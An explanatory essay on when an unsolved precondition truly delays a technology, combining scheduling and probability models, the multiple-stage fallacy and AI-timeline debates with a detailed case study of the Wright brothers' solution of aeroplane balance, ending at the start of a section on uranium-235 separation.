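# When a hard precondition delays a technology, and when it does not

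## What an argument from a hard precondition has to show

Some forecasters predict when a technology will arrive by extrapolating trends or looking up how long similar projects took. Others reason from what the technology requires. In almost every field, some of them argue that a technology must be a long way off because it needs something that nobody knows how to provide. Sceptics have argued this about fusion power, which needs control of a hot plasma, about quantum computers, which need protection from errors, and about artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human beings, which may need abilities of the brain that machines lack.

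Forecasts of this kind have been both too late and too early. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. For half a century, people have predicted that fusion power is twenty years away. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites both cases and concludes that scientists and engineers have been far better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive.

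The *milestone* is the achievement someone is forecasting, stated precisely enough to tell whether it has happened. A *precondition* is something that someone claims must be in place before anyone can reach the milestone. An *appeal to complexity* is an argument that a milestone is far off because it involves something complex, poorly understood or hard to reproduce.

The wording of the milestone determines what counts as a precondition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an essay contest and used the contest's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They interpreted this as requiring deployment at scale by 2043, which makes cheap, capable robots and an enormous expansion of chip production preconditions. A machine that outthought every human but cost too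 much to run would not count. If the milestone required only such a machine, neither precondition would apply, and a forecaster could give a much earlier date without disagreeing with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about any fact.

### The missing premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The milestone needs X.
2. X is hard, and solving it will take a long time.
3. So the milestone is a long time away.

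The first step often has weaker support than it appears to. X may be a feature of the natural version, as flapping wings are a feature of birds, or the design that engineers currently favour may depend on it. Neither fact makes X unavoidable. A *route* is one way of reaching the milestone, with its own set of preconditions. X is *necessary* if every route that could reach the milestone in the period under discussion requires it. Saying that X is necessary is a strong claim, because it covers routes that nobody has yet tried or thought of.

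The second step has a different gap, because a ten-year problem doesn't delay the milestone if everything else the milestone needs will also take ten years. The delay depends on the *lag*, which is how much later X arrives than the other preconditions of its route.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a January 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo turned these gaps into two conditions. The essay is about transformative AI, which is roughly AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo applied the word "bogus" to arguments that such AI is not near because some property X seems important to how the brain works, nobody knows how to give X to a machine, and evolution took a long time to produce it. To repair such an argument, he wrote, its author has to show both that X is probably necessary and that people will not work out X fairly quickly once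 the other main requirements are met. His precedent was flight, since in his data the first aeroplanes appeared at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight.

Each condition can fail by itself. An aeroplane does not need to flap, however hard flapping is to imitate. It does need to balance in the air, but Kokotajlo thinks balance turned out to be "insufficiently difficult" to cause a long wait. He did not claim that every argument of this type must fail. He sketched one, about how much data a learning system needs, that he thought had the right form, although he did not accept it. Kokotajlo wrote as someone who expected such AI soon, and he still expects it. In early 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, made its median dates for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

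The two conditions establish whether X delays the milestone, but not how long the milestone takes after X. That depends on the *remaining work*, which is whatever people still have to do between meeting the last precondition and reaching the milestone, such as combining the parts, testing the result and getting the cost down. Forecasters who concentrate on one famous obstacle tend to forget this work. After saying for years that X is holding the technology back, they can make the opposite mistake and expect the technology as soon as a laboratory announces X. The optimist in Kokotajlo's essay, a character called Shorty, explicitly grants that there will be "lots of details to work out" once neural networks are big enough, and supposes that this will take no more than a few years. The pessimist, Longs, calls that a huge understatement. Much of their quarrel is about remaining work, although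 both mostly discuss differences between machines and nature.

### A model of the timing

Operations researchers, who study how to plan large sets of tasks, have terms for situations like this. Möhring, Skutella and Stork (1999), in *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints*, distinguish a job that must wait for all of its predecessors (an AND constraint) from a job that must wait for at least one of them (an OR constraint). *Parameterized complexity of scheduling unit-time jobs with generalized precedence constraints* (2025) borrows the example of taking a product apart from earlier work by Goldwasser, Lotombe and Motwani. A mechanic may be able to reach a part from several directions, so that removing any one of several other parts is enough.

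The timing rule follows from the definitions. As Happach and Schulz (2020), in *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems*, write it, a job under an AND constraint finishes no earlier than the latest of its predecessors plus its own processing time. Under an OR constraint, the earliest predecessor takes the place of the latest. A technology combines the two. Within a route every precondition has to be in place, but any one route will do. So:

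*arrival date = the minimum, over all routes, of (the date of the route's latest precondition + the route's remaining work)*

Suppose there are two routes to a flying machine. Route A needs a good enough engine, which will take 5 years, and X, which will take 10. The two can be developed in parallel, and 2 years of work remain once both are ready, so Route A takes 12 years. Route B uses a clumsier design that doesn't need X, and takes 9 years in all. The flying machine therefore arrives in year 9, by Route B.

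The delay X causes is the time that would be saved if somebody solved it today. Route A would then wait only for the engine, and would take 5 + 2 = 7 years. Arrival would move from year 9 to year 7, so X causes a two-year delay even though it takes ten years to solve.

| Year in which X arrives | Route A takes | Route B takes | Milestone arrives | Delay due to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
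| 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 30 | 32 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Extra time spent on X delays the milestone only between year 5, when the engine is ready, and year 7, when Route B is ready. Even if X took thirty years or proved impossible, the milestone would still arrive in year 9. Without Route B, X would be necessary, and the delay would equal its lag of five years, half of what the phrase "a ten-year problem" suggests.

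The model leaves things out, some of which favour the sceptic. It assumes that different people work on the engine and on X at the same time. A small field with one competent team is closer to the case Happach and Schulz study, a single machine that can do only one job at a time. If that team has to finish the engine before starting on X, the times add up, and Route A takes 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 years. But once the engine exists and X is visibly the last obstacle, money and talent may move to X, and a problem that would have taken ten years at the old level of effort may take four.

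A forecaster who uses a single best guess for each date will be too optimistic about a route with many preconditions and too pessimistic about a milestone with many routes. Suppose a route has two preconditions, each equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 15, independently of the other. Each arrives in year 10 on average, but the later of the two arrives in year 15 three times out of four, so the route has to wait until year 12.5 on average. Now suppose a milestone can be reached by either of two independent routes, each equally likely to be ready in year 5 or year 15. The earlier route is ready in year 5 three times out of four, so the milestone can be reached in year 7.5 on average.

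The list of routes is the hardest input to get. A sceptic can sometimes make the task easier by keeping the period short. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue at length that any transformative AGI built by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors from capital-intensive factories. Their claim requires only that no other kind of computer could mature in twenty years, which is much easier to defend than the claim that no other kind is possible.

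### Several obstacles at once

The argument usually has to use probabilities, because nobody knows for sure whether X is necessary or when it will arrive. Suppose X is necessary with probability 0.6 and, if it is necessary, will stay unsolved for ten years with probability 0.5. Then the chance of waiting more than ten years for the milestone is at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It may be higher, because something else could hold the milestone up even if X does not. Showing that X is hard supports only the second probability, so the argument also has to give reasons to think X is necessary.

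A single obstacle with a 0.3 probability of blocking the milestone for a decade does not make a long delay likely. But sceptics usually name several obstacles. If they name five, each with that probability, and the five are independent, the chance that none of them blocks the milestone for a decade is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.83. A long list can therefore make a strong case for delay even if no single obstacle is decisive.

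If the five obstacles are perfectly correlated, though, the chance that at least one blocks the milestone stays at 0.3. This would be so if a single discovery would clear all five, or if they were five descriptions of the same gap in knowledge. Real cases lie somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that some route avoids all five obstacles, and that otherwise all five must be cleared and each has an independent 0.5 chance of lasting ten years. Any one obstacle alone still has a 0.3 chance of blocking the milestone, but the chance that at least one does is now 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 0.58. Listing all five strengthens the sceptic's case, but adding more can never raise the chance above 0.6, because no obstacle on the list bears on whether the other route exists.

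Forecasters often do the same calculation in reverse, by listing steps that must all succeed and multiplying their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten steps. They give 60% to inventing the right algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour, 60% to cheap, good robots, and 46% to a massive expansion of chips and power. The other five steps are avoiding derailment by regulation, delay caused by AI, war, pandemics and economic depression, and each gets between 70% and 95%. The product of all ten is 0.4%. The five technical steps alone give about 1%, so the other five lower the estimate less than the technical ones do. The first two steps together have a probability of 24%, so the estimate again depends heavily on the choice of milestone.

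### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is "almost fated to produce low odds". A forecaster who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance gets an overall chance of 11%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the error this method can produce.

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver divided the contest into six stages, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. By March 2016 Trump had survived four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 74%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting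 probability might have been reasonable, but he objected to the estimates for the later stages, because a Trump who had already won four times was plainly not the candidate Silver had in mind when he wrote down 50% for the fifth.

Yudkowsky put this error first. People multiply the probability of each stage as it looks today, when they should ask how likely each stage is if all the earlier ones have succeeded. He added that even people who know this rule don't adjust far enough, because they learn less from imagining a surprise than from experiencing one. Another error is to count a stage as required when there is a way around it. People also prefer middling probabilities. Someone reluctant to assign 95% to a stage can drive the estimated chance of anything towards zero by dividing it into enough stages, and a motivated sceptic has a reason to do so.

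Arguments from preconditions can contain all of these errors. Calling X necessary without checking the other routes overlooks alternatives. Treating obstacles as independent, when progress on one would reveal or cause progress on the others, is a case of using today's probabilities. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a related problem with claims that at least one item on a list will happen, which is that slightly generous estimates for each item add up to a large total. A list of obstacles, any one of which would be enough to cause delay, has this problem too. Here, overestimating the chance that some step fails is the same error as underestimating the chance that every step succeeds.

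People disagree about whether the method is a fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic. The programmer Jeff Kaufman wrote *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) because Yudkowsky had cited his estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an "absolutely ridiculous" example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he knew of one main path to revival and no serious alternative, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen A, B and C happen and fully take in what that would imply, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he defended the method in general, saying that businesses estimate what share of visitors will become customers much better by going step by step than by guessing the total. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's text, a commenter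 recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time. AronT claims in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that the method gives systematically low answers. Nobody in this dispute has produced the count of successes and failures that Kaufman said was needed.

Psychological experiments do not settle it either, because they have found biases of both kinds. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes an experiment in which people chose between bets on coloured marbles. They liked best a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which succeeds 48% of the time. They liked least a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which succeeds 52% of the time. People overrate the chance that everything goes right, so a list of what might go wrong is a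 useful corrective. Yet *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports that experienced auditors from large international accounting firms more than doubled their estimate of a hypothesis when the experimenters split it into four parts that were formally equivalent to the whole. A reader who feels more doubtful after ten obstacles than after three may therefore be responding to the obstacles themselves or only to the way they were split.

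Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew these criticisms and answered two of them. They say that their steps are generic enough to cover many paths, and that their later estimates are conditional, since on the way to transformative AGI they expect faster construction of chip factories, but also more war and regulation, than they would otherwise. They do not consider the preference for middling probabilities. In an exchange about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic questioned the conditioning. The reply was that they had conditioned on forerunners such as expensive human-level AGI, and saw no reason to expect an explosion of productivity in building factories and power plants. The critic answered that AI would already be speeding up research and doing other useful work for many years before the milestone. The disagreement is over how correlated the steps are. If progress on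 the first makes the fifth much easier, the true product is well above 0.4%.

### What a list of unsolved problems is worth as evidence

So far each obstacle has come with a probability, but many appeals to complexity don't include one. They list things that nobody can do yet and leave the audience to infer that the milestone is far off. Such a list may well be accurate, but an equally accurate list might exist even if the milestone were close.

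Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. What counts is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Let "far" and "near" be the two hypotheses, with even odds to begin with. If the milestone is far, there will certainly be an impressive list of unsolved problems, so the list has a probability of 1.0. If the milestone is near, the list is still very likely; call it 0.95. Then

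*P(far, given the list) = (0.5 × 1.0) / (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.51*

The belief has moved from 50% to 51%. Adding more facts does not help much. Ten facts of this strength would bring it to 63% if they were independent, and unsolved problems in one field rarely are. Kokotajlo called such a list "basically zero evidence" in this sense. He argued that if transformative AI were near, there would still be many features of the brain that nobody could reproduce.

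Yudkowsky makes a similar point about experts in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He writes that people confidently judge something to be far away because they think "I don't see how to do the thing", and that they think this both fifty years and two years before it happens. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by their current tools, although the people who eventually solve the problem will have better ones. He also claims that nobody is likely to know what is missing, and how hard it is to get, until the problem is solved. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a field with a settled theory can sometimes calculate what it lacks, and how much, long before it can build anything.

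The figure of 0.95 is an assumption, and a sceptic should question it, because some facts are much less likely when the milestone is near. Suppose X is demonstrably necessary and has resisted years of well-funded work while everything around it improved. One might put the probability of seeing that at 0.25 if the milestone were near. The same calculation then moves someone who starts at 50% to 80% confidence that the milestone is not near. The shift is larger because the evidence now shows both that X is necessary and that progress on it has lagged.

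Weak evidence that a technology is far off does not make it more likely to be near. Someone who is 90% confident that it is far off, perhaps because comparable projects took decades, will be 90.5% confident after hearing the list, and has no reason to become less confident because the list was unimpressive.

### Substitution

The timing model treated the dates of preconditions as fixed and independent. These dates are often connected, because progress on one part of a design changes how much the other parts matter. A *key variable* is a measurable quantity whose growth makes the whole design problem easier, such as engine power per unit of weight in aviation. *Substitution* means using more of a key variable to make up for an unsolved part of the design. For example, a plane with a powerful enough engine can fly with poor wings.

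Kokotajlo argues that more engine power makes it easier to find a design that works, because more designs work, including crude ones, and so the builder needs fewer insights. He accepts that even a hundred times more power would not have got Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine into the air.

Substitution first affects whether a precondition is necessary. On Route A, ignoring Route B, the engine arrives in year 5 and X in year 10, and two years of remaining work bring the technology in year 12. The engine of year 5 is just good enough for a machine that has X, but engines go on improving. If by year 7 they are powerful enough for an ugly machine without X, this new route brings the technology in year 9. X was necessary at the engine power of year 5 but not at that of year 7. A sceptic who called X indispensable in year 5 would have been right about every machine that anyone could build then.

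The engine can also shorten the lag. With the year-5 engine, builders can test their ideas about X on real machines for the first time, and a stronger engine may make a rough version of X good enough. If they have a good enough X by year 7 instead of year 10, the lag shrinks from five years to two, and arrival again moves from year 12 to year 9. Kokotajlo adds that in the case of AI, builders can also use more computing power to search automatically for the missing design. A forecast based on the slow progress on X before the engine existed will miss these effects.

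Increasing the key variable may do nothing for X, or may become unaffordable before it does enough. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay raised fusion as a possible counterexample. Kokotajlo replied by doubting that higher temperature and pressure make a plasma easier to control, but asked whether that was wrong. Where substitution fails, X is still necessary and still lags, and the sceptic's argument is strongest. It is therefore useful to measure how the difficulty of X changes as the key variable grows. If each doubling of the variable leaves X about as hard as before, a few more doublings will not remove the obstacle.

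## Powered flight and the problem of balance

Balloonists had flown since the eighteenth century, and from 1898 the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont steered petrol-powered airships over Paris. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, were the first to fly a machine heavier than air under its own power, on 17 December 1903 near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly!* quotes Orville's definition of the achievement, which is the milestone in this case. A machine carrying a man had raised itself by its own power, flown forward without losing speed, and landed at a point as high as its starting point.

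On 9 October 1903 the New York Times published an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Two days earlier an aircraft designed by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had crashed into the Potomac River. The editorial argued that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years of evolution to fly easily, and one with no wings might need ten thousand. On that basis, it estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years, provided they could also get round the existing relation between the weight of materials and their strength. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from the Experimental Aircraft Association, takes its title from the gap between their flight and the lower estimate.

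This estimate rests on an appeal to complexity. Both ends of the range are a thousand times the corresponding figure for birds, and the author gave no good reason for the multiplier. The time evolution needs is also a poor guide to how long an engineer will take, because evolution works without foresight and has to produce an animal that feeds and breeds as well as flies.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a more serious case. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he wrote that the answer depended first of all on whether people would make "the requisite scientific discoveries". In October 1903 he added an argument from geometry, which a newspaper summarised under the title *The Prospects for Flying*. If a builder enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. Doubling every dimension therefore makes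 the machine eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb concluded that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. He did not think flight would always be impossible, however. Today in Science History quotes him as thinking it quite likely that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than any bird.

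Newcomb was in effect claiming that some undiscovered material or force was necessary. The cube law is correct, but it limits how far a given design can be enlarged and does not show that the smallest useful machine is already too heavy. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can stay up by flying faster. The aeroplane that flew that December was made of spruce, ash, muslin and wire, and had a simplified car engine. Its longest flight that day, 852 feet, did not meet Newcomb's milestone of flying long distances. Harry Atwood's flight from St. Louis to New York in 1911 did, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's demonstration.

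### Wilbur Wright's diagnosis

Two years before these arguments appeared, Wilbur Wright gave engineers a much better account of what was missing. Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers on 18 September, sorted the difficulties into three classes: building the wings, generating and applying the power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He considered wings and power already solved "to a certain extent". He said the age of flying machines would arrive once someone worked out balance and steering, because all other difficulties were minor. He identified the obstacle correctly, yet he made his fifty-year forecast in the same year.

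Wilbur's evidence was the inventor Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine, which weighed 8,000 pounds. It had lifted itself off the ground and kept up a speed of 30 to 40 miles per hour, but had failed because nobody could balance and steer it. An online transcription of the lecture dates this to 1884, which must be a mistake, since Wilbur added that nearly eight years had passed. That points to 1893 or 1894, and Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, also puts Maxim's experiment in the 1890s.

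Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who had designed gliders, introduced the lecture with figures for engines. Fifteen years earlier, he said, the lightest steam engines were marine engines, at 60 pounds per horsepower. Locomotives weighed 200, and gas (internal combustion) engines weighed far more than marine engines. Engineers who looked into flight soon decided that the lack of a light motor was the great obstacle. By 1901, some steam engines weighed 10 pounds per horsepower and some gas engines 12.5 to 15. Chanute said the remaining problem was "that of safety or that of stability".

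How light the engine had to be depended on the wings. In level flight the lift equals the weight, and the engine has to overcome the drag, so:

*power needed = weight × speed ÷ (ratio of lift to drag)*

Wilbur Wright gave enough figures to calculate the power needed for the glider he had flown that summer. With a man on board, it weighed 240 pounds and met 40 pounds of resistance at 24 miles per hour, so its ratio of lift to drag was 6 and it needed about 2.6 horsepower (his own figure was 2⅓). A 100-pound engine would raise the total weight to 340 pounds. To support that, the same wings at the same angle would have to fly at about 29 miles per hour, which would take about 4.3 horsepower. Wright thought a 100-pound engine giving 6 horsepower would do, which leaves a reasonable margin for propeller losses. He added that several builders had already made engines weighing about half as much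 per horsepower.

The brothers started on an engine only after their gliders worked. In 1902 they asked manufacturers for one that weighed less than 200 pounds and gave at least 8 horsepower. According to Smithsonian Magazine, only one manufacturer said he had such an engine, and they didn't believe his rating. They sketched their own, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built it in six weeks. It weighed 180 pounds and gave 12 horsepower.

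| Engine | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 |
| Lightest marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 |
| What the Wrights asked manufacturers for, 1902 | 25 |
| What Wilbur Wright thought sufficient, 1901 | 17 |
| Engine of the first flight, 1903 | 15 |
| Gas engines, according to Chanute, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 |
| Light steam engines, according to Chanute, 1901 | 10 |
| Lightest engines Wilbur Wright mentioned, 1901 | 9 |

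The engine that flew in 1903 was no lighter for its power than the gas engines Chanute had described two years before. Hobbs points out that the Wrights wanted better performance than any standard engine of the time offered, so they could not buy one. But a bicycle mechanic built theirs in six weeks, so the lack of a suitable engine was not what held back powered flight.

### How the Wrights learned to balance

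The pressure of the air on a wing acts as if concentrated at one point, the centre of pressure. A flying machine stays level only while that point is in line with the machine's centre of gravity. Each gust changes the angle at which the wind meets the wing, which moves the centre of pressure. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who made about two thousand glides before a fall killed him in 1896, dealt with this by swinging his body to bring the centre of gravity back under the centre of pressure. Wilbur Wright thought no pilot could do this quickly enough for long.

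He nevertheless credited Lilienthal with seeing that balance was the first problem to solve and that nobody needed an engine to work on it. A glider uses gravity as its motor, which he told the engineers cost nothing and "never had to be sent to the shop for repairs". Earlier inventors had spent many thousands of dollars fitting engines to machines that turned out to be uncontrollable.

The Wrights calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, in glides of about ten seconds each. That would be too little practice for a cyclist to ride safely through a crowded city. The Wrights concluded that the problem of balance had gone unsolved for so long because no one had been able to practise enough. They planned to practise for hours at a time by flying a glider like a kite, on a rope in a steady wind, with a man on board.

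In 1900 this plan failed, because their first glider had much less lift than the published tables predicted. They had expected a wind of about 21 miles per hour to carry a man with the wings tilted at 3 degrees, but it took 25 miles per hour and a tilt nearer 20 degrees. They got about two minutes of gliding instead of hours of practice. They were still able to test two new controls. The pilot corrected a sideways tilt by twisting the wings, so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other and lifted more. He raised or lowered the nose by moving the forward elevator, a small horizontal surface in front of the wings. Both controls worked better than shifting his body.

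The 1901 glider had nearly twice the wing area of its predecessor, and at first the pilot could barely control it. He needed the full power of the elevator to keep from diving into the ground or rising until the machine lost all headway. The brothers eventually found the cause by flying one wing alone on a cord. In a light wind it pulled upwards, but in a strong wind, which it met at a smaller angle, it pulled downwards. On a deeply curved wing, the centre of pressure moves forward as the angle decreases, but below a certain angle it moves rapidly back. Their elevator, which they had designed for the forward movement, was making the backward movement worse. They flattened the curve of the ribs, regained control, and were soon gliding nearly 400 feet.

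The lift was still only about a third of what the brothers had calculated. Wright blamed a wind gauge that read too high, an accepted coefficient of air pressure that was at least 20 per cent too large, and an error of nearly 50 per cent in Lilienthal's table. Wing design was therefore less settled than the opening of his lecture suggested. That autumn they built a wind tunnel in their workshop and measured wing shapes themselves.

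Wings based on these measurements gave the 1902 glider the lift the Wrights wanted, and they added a fixed vertical tail. The glider flew well, but occasionally one wingtip rose and would not come down when the pilot twisted the wings. The glider then slid sideways towards the low wing, and air striking the side of the tail swung it into a spin. On the night of 2 October, Orville worked out that the tail was causing the spin and should be movable. Wilbur agreed, and they connected it to the wing-twisting control so that the pilot could work both with one movement of his hips. Over five days later that month, they made hundreds of glides, the longest of 622 feet. They could now control the glider about all three axes.

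The first powered flight came fourteen months later, and the engine took only a small part of that time. The propellers took longer. The brothers had hoped to borrow a theory from ship design, but found that shipbuilders worked by trial and error, so they spent months working out that a propeller is a wing travelling in a spiral. In November 1903 the propeller shafts tore loose, and Chanute warned them that engineers usually allowed for a 20 per cent loss of power in transmission, while the brothers had allowed for 5. For a while they put their own chances at no better than even, although they knew more about the remaining work than anyone else and were a month from succeeding.

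On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four flights, the first of 120 feet and the last of 852 feet in 59 seconds. The elevator was too sensitive, and the last flight ended when the machine darted into the ground. Wright and Wright recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that when they resumed in 1904, they soon found that they had not entirely solved the problem of balance. In circling, the machine sometimes rolled over, whatever the pilot did. They overcame this only at the end of September 1905, almost two years after the first flight, and on 5 October Wilbur flew about 24 miles without landing. Few people noticed either the first flights or the later success in turning. Chanute (1904), surveying the field that March, wrote only of "dawnings" of a solution.

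### Did engines set the date?

Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk emphasises engines, arguing that aeroplanes arrived when engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight. Its evidence is a graph in which the figure for engines climbs through the nineteenth century towards a bar marking the figure for birds. Kokotajlo had heard an account of the invention that focused entirely on insight and experiment. He concluded from the graph that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

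Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before looking at any data. Halfway through his first draft, he checked the Wrights' engine and found its ratio close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mostly from before 1910. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines he had heard of. For steam, he mostly had the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half of that weight, so many of the steam points should be somewhat higher. The bar for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo argues that doubling or halving it would leave the picture much the same, which is fair on the scale of a century.

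He also estimates that human muscle, even at peak effort, has only about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The first aeroplane engines may therefore have been the first to produce much more power for their weight than a man pedalling or flapping. This helps explain why centuries of human-powered attempts failed.

Wilbur Wright's physical argument for the importance of engines is stronger than the graph. A boat that reaches 40 miles per hour with 1,000 horsepower will still reach 4 miles per hour with 1 horsepower, so shipbuilders could start with weak engines and improve them. He reckoned that a flying machine that needs 1,000 horsepower to reach 50 miles per hour cannot stay up at all with less than 500. A better engine that is still below that threshold would not make sustained flight possible.

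But parity with bird muscle is not that threshold, because the power an engine had to supply depended on how well the builder understood wings. By the power formula, doubling the ratio of lift to drag halves the power needed, so the Wrights' wind tunnel tests let them fly with a weaker engine. One technology arriving near one benchmark is also a small sample, and Kokotajlo himself called the case weak evidence for forecasts about other technologies.

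The dates leave open the possibility that control mattered. Gas engines were good enough by 1901 at the latest, and steam engines may have been good enough sooner. If steam engines improved at a steady rate between Chanute's two figures, they met the Wrights' specification of 25 pounds per horsepower in about 1893, around the time Maxim's machine lifted itself. That date is probably too early for a small aeroplane, since Hobbs considers steam impractical for a machine of the size the Wrights planned, and nobody in 1893 had wings as good as theirs.

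If someone had solved control well before the engines were ready, and the remaining work had still taken a little over a year, the first flight would have come between about 1895 and 1902. On the timing model, the lack of control therefore delayed flight by between one and eight years. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade roughly holds, because the whole lag is under ten years, and the lack of control accounts for most of the wait within that decade.

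Gliders raise a further difficulty for the claim. Nothing in the 1902 glider depended on recent progress in engines, and a patient experimenter could have built something similar much earlier. Perhaps few people tried because there was no engine in sight to make the effort worthwhile. Chanute's remark that engineers had "fought shy" of the subject supports this. If this explanation is right, better engines hastened the work on control by attracting people to it. Yet Wilbur traced his own interest to the news of Lilienthal's death. The evidence does not show how much of the timing was due to engines and how much to chance.

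### Whether power could replace control

Langley's aircraft comes closest to an experiment on this question. Langley had a large War Department grant and a full staff, and he and his engineer, Charles Manly, concentrated on the engine. Hobbs writes that Manly's aim was so far beyond existing practice that many people thought it impossible, and that he achieved it. His engine gave about 50 horsepower, roughly four times as much as the Wrights', but the frame had no adequate means of steering. On 7 October 1903 a catapult launched the aircraft off a houseboat with Manly aboard, and it plunged into the river. They tried again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, and the wings crumpled.

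James Tobin, in a book excerpted by Smithsonian Magazine, says that Langley and the Wrights defined the problem differently and that Langley "got it wrong". The crashes don't quite prove this, because Langley blamed the launching gear for the October failure, and in December the structure gave way before Manly could have lost his balance. They do show that four times the power could not make up for a weak frame. Trials in 1914, during a patent dispute between the Wrights and the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss, give more direct evidence about steering. With 35 horsepower, Langley's rebuilt aircraft could not stay up for more than five seconds, and even with an 80-horsepower engine, none of its pilots could turn it more than a few degrees.

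When Kokotajlo argued that power could replace insight, he was thinking of a much larger surplus, with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight. He suggested that a crude design would then fly, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a small steering propeller, and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. A reader pointed out that the low centre of gravity would not keep it upright. A pendulum swings back because its pivot stays put and always pulls it upwards. Rotors fixed to a craft tilt with it, and their thrust then pushes the craft sideways without turning it upright. Kokotajlo conceded the mistake, called it embarrassing, and noted in a later review that his example had contradicted his point, though he still thinks the general point is sound.

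The argument is sound for wings and weight. An engine with twice the power can drive a machine with half the ratio of lift to drag, and a craft with enough power can do without wings. But extra thrust does not keep a machine balanced. Modern drones look rather like Kokotajlo's craft, with rotors, ample power and no wings, and they stay upright because a computer adjusts the speed of each rotor many times a second. These electronics replace the pilot's skill, and they were not available in 1903, however powerful the engine.

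When a milestone is defined more loosely, it is easier to substitute something else for part of a precondition. If a short hop counts as flight, plenty of power and a little control may be enough. In November 1906 Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in a straight line near Paris, with a 50-horsepower engine and much cruder controls than the Wrights had. But no engine then in prospect was powerful enough to make control unnecessary for a machine that had to turn and come back.

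In 1901, flight required balance, nobody could provide it, and stronger engines would not help. But the long history of failure was weak evidence that a solution was far off, because people had done very little work of the kind that eventually solved the problem. Most of the money had gone into engines and into machines that their pilots could not control, and the most experienced glider pilot in the world had spent five hours in the air. Two people with a few gliders and a homemade wind tunnel needed only three seasons to solve most of the problem.

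## The atomic bomb and the separation of uranium-235

Unlike learning to balance an aeroplane, overcoming the main obstacle to an atomic bomb took factories that few governments could afford. The milestone here is a working bomb powered by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Chemists in Berlin detected fission at the end of 1938.

A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each splitting atom split further atoms. In natural uranium, only the rare isotope (variety of atom) uranium-235 splits readily enough to sustain one at explosive speed. It makes up about 0.7 per cent of the metal, and the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs too many neutrons without splitting, so the makers of a uranium bomb first had to separate the two. They could not use ordinary chemical methods because, as Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* explains, the isotopes behave almost identically in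 chemical reactions.

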